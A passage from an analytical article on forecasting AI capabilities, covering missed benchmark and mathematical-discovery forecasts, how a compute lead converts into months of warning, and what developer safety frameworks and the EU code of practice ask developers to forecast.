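Not all of Todd's forecasts were too low. The forecast of 6 hours for the software tasks seemed on track in October, and a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on overall employment and economic growth by then.

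#### Misjudging a trend that everyone could see

Everything forecast in the table was already rising, and the forecasters knew it would keep rising but misjudged how fast. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

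Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the starting point. The best score was 2% when Epoch AI's survey began, but 24% once OpenAI announced its o3 model. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. A forecaster might have assumed that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) would grow by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025. That factor was 34 if measured from 2%, but only about 2 if measured from 24%, so the forecast for the end of 2026 would be either 96% or 60%. The 96% forecast turned out to be close, but both were reasonable interpretations of the progress in 2025.

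Finetuning wouldn't have helped much with these questions, because the models already scored above chance. The forecasters needed a better estimate of how fast developers would improve their models, especially through methods other than pretraining.

#### Missing a new ability

The forecasts about mathematical discovery failed in another way. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of this kind of success by December 2027 at 7%.

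No benchmark showed rising scores on famous open problems. The closest trend was in FrontierMath scores, but FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd expected a wider gap between solving those and having a new idea. Forecasters therefore had to judge how one ability would lead to another, much as a developer would have to judge whether a precursor skill is enough for the task of interest.

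Forecasts made before an ability emerges are supposed to prevent this sort of miss. But it is hard to see how anyone could have used the emergence law here, since nobody has a set of solutions to unsolved problems. A forecaster could have used problems solved in the past, provided the models hadn't seen the solutions in pretraining.

### How much time a fourfold lead gives

Snell and colleagues' longest lead was 4.3 times in training compute, but a safety team or a government plans in months. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of r times in compute corresponds to

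time in years = ln r / ln g

Analysts commonly put g at four to five for the years up to 2024. The current figure is uncertain because developers publish little about the compute used for their newest models.

| Annual growth in training compute | Lead of 1.9 times | Lead of 4 times | Lead of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 5.0 years |
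| 5-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 4.3 years |

The leads on the four OpenLLaMA benchmarks would therefore range from roughly five months to a year. The finetuning runs would take up some of that time, and outsiders would also lose some of it waiting for access to the strongest model.

Improvements in algorithms shorten the warning further. If better methods also made each FLOP three times as effective every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a fourfold lead would last about six months. The threefold figure is only an illustration, since progress differs between tasks, as it does between MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro.

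Changes made after pretraining can make an ability appear at a lower level of pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with ordinary prompts and with chain-of-thought prompts, which show the model how to reason step by step before it answers. At the compute of Llama 2's 70B model, the curves give 17% and 61%. To reach 61% with ordinary prompts, a model would need about 70 times as much compute, if the curve holds that far. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the threshold for ordinary prompts would still have underestimated what the model could do with chain-of-thought prompts.

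Reinforcement learning and better tools for agents can have similar effects, and developers can apply them to existing models. So the conversion from compute to months estimates the time available if methods don't change.

### What safety frameworks ask developers to forecast

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set out what to do once a model has a dangerous ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that the model's early evaluation results were too strong to rule out this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

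That was a useful warning, and it came before AISI published its results. But it was an assessment of a model that OpenAI had already trained.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, came closer to addressing the next model. It called for full testing whenever a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements in finetuning and similar methods. It also asked for informal forecasts of whether further training would change the results before the next round of tests. A finetuning forecast with a lead of 4.3 would just cover the fourfold interval, but a lead of 1.9 would be too short.

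The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more explicit forecasts. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and the uncertainty.

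The code lets developers choose their forecasting method. It mentions finetuning as a way for evaluators to bring out what an existing model can do during testing. Neither the code nor the two companies' policies call for finetuning weak models to predict the abilities of stronger ones.

A developer could still use the emergence law to make the estimate that the code requires, but the estimate must be a date, and the law gives a pretraining loss. The developer would first have to predict how much compute its next recipe needs to reach that loss, and then when it will have that compute. It would also have to decide which test score corresponds to a higher tier of risk, since the law predicts only the loss at which a score starts to rise.
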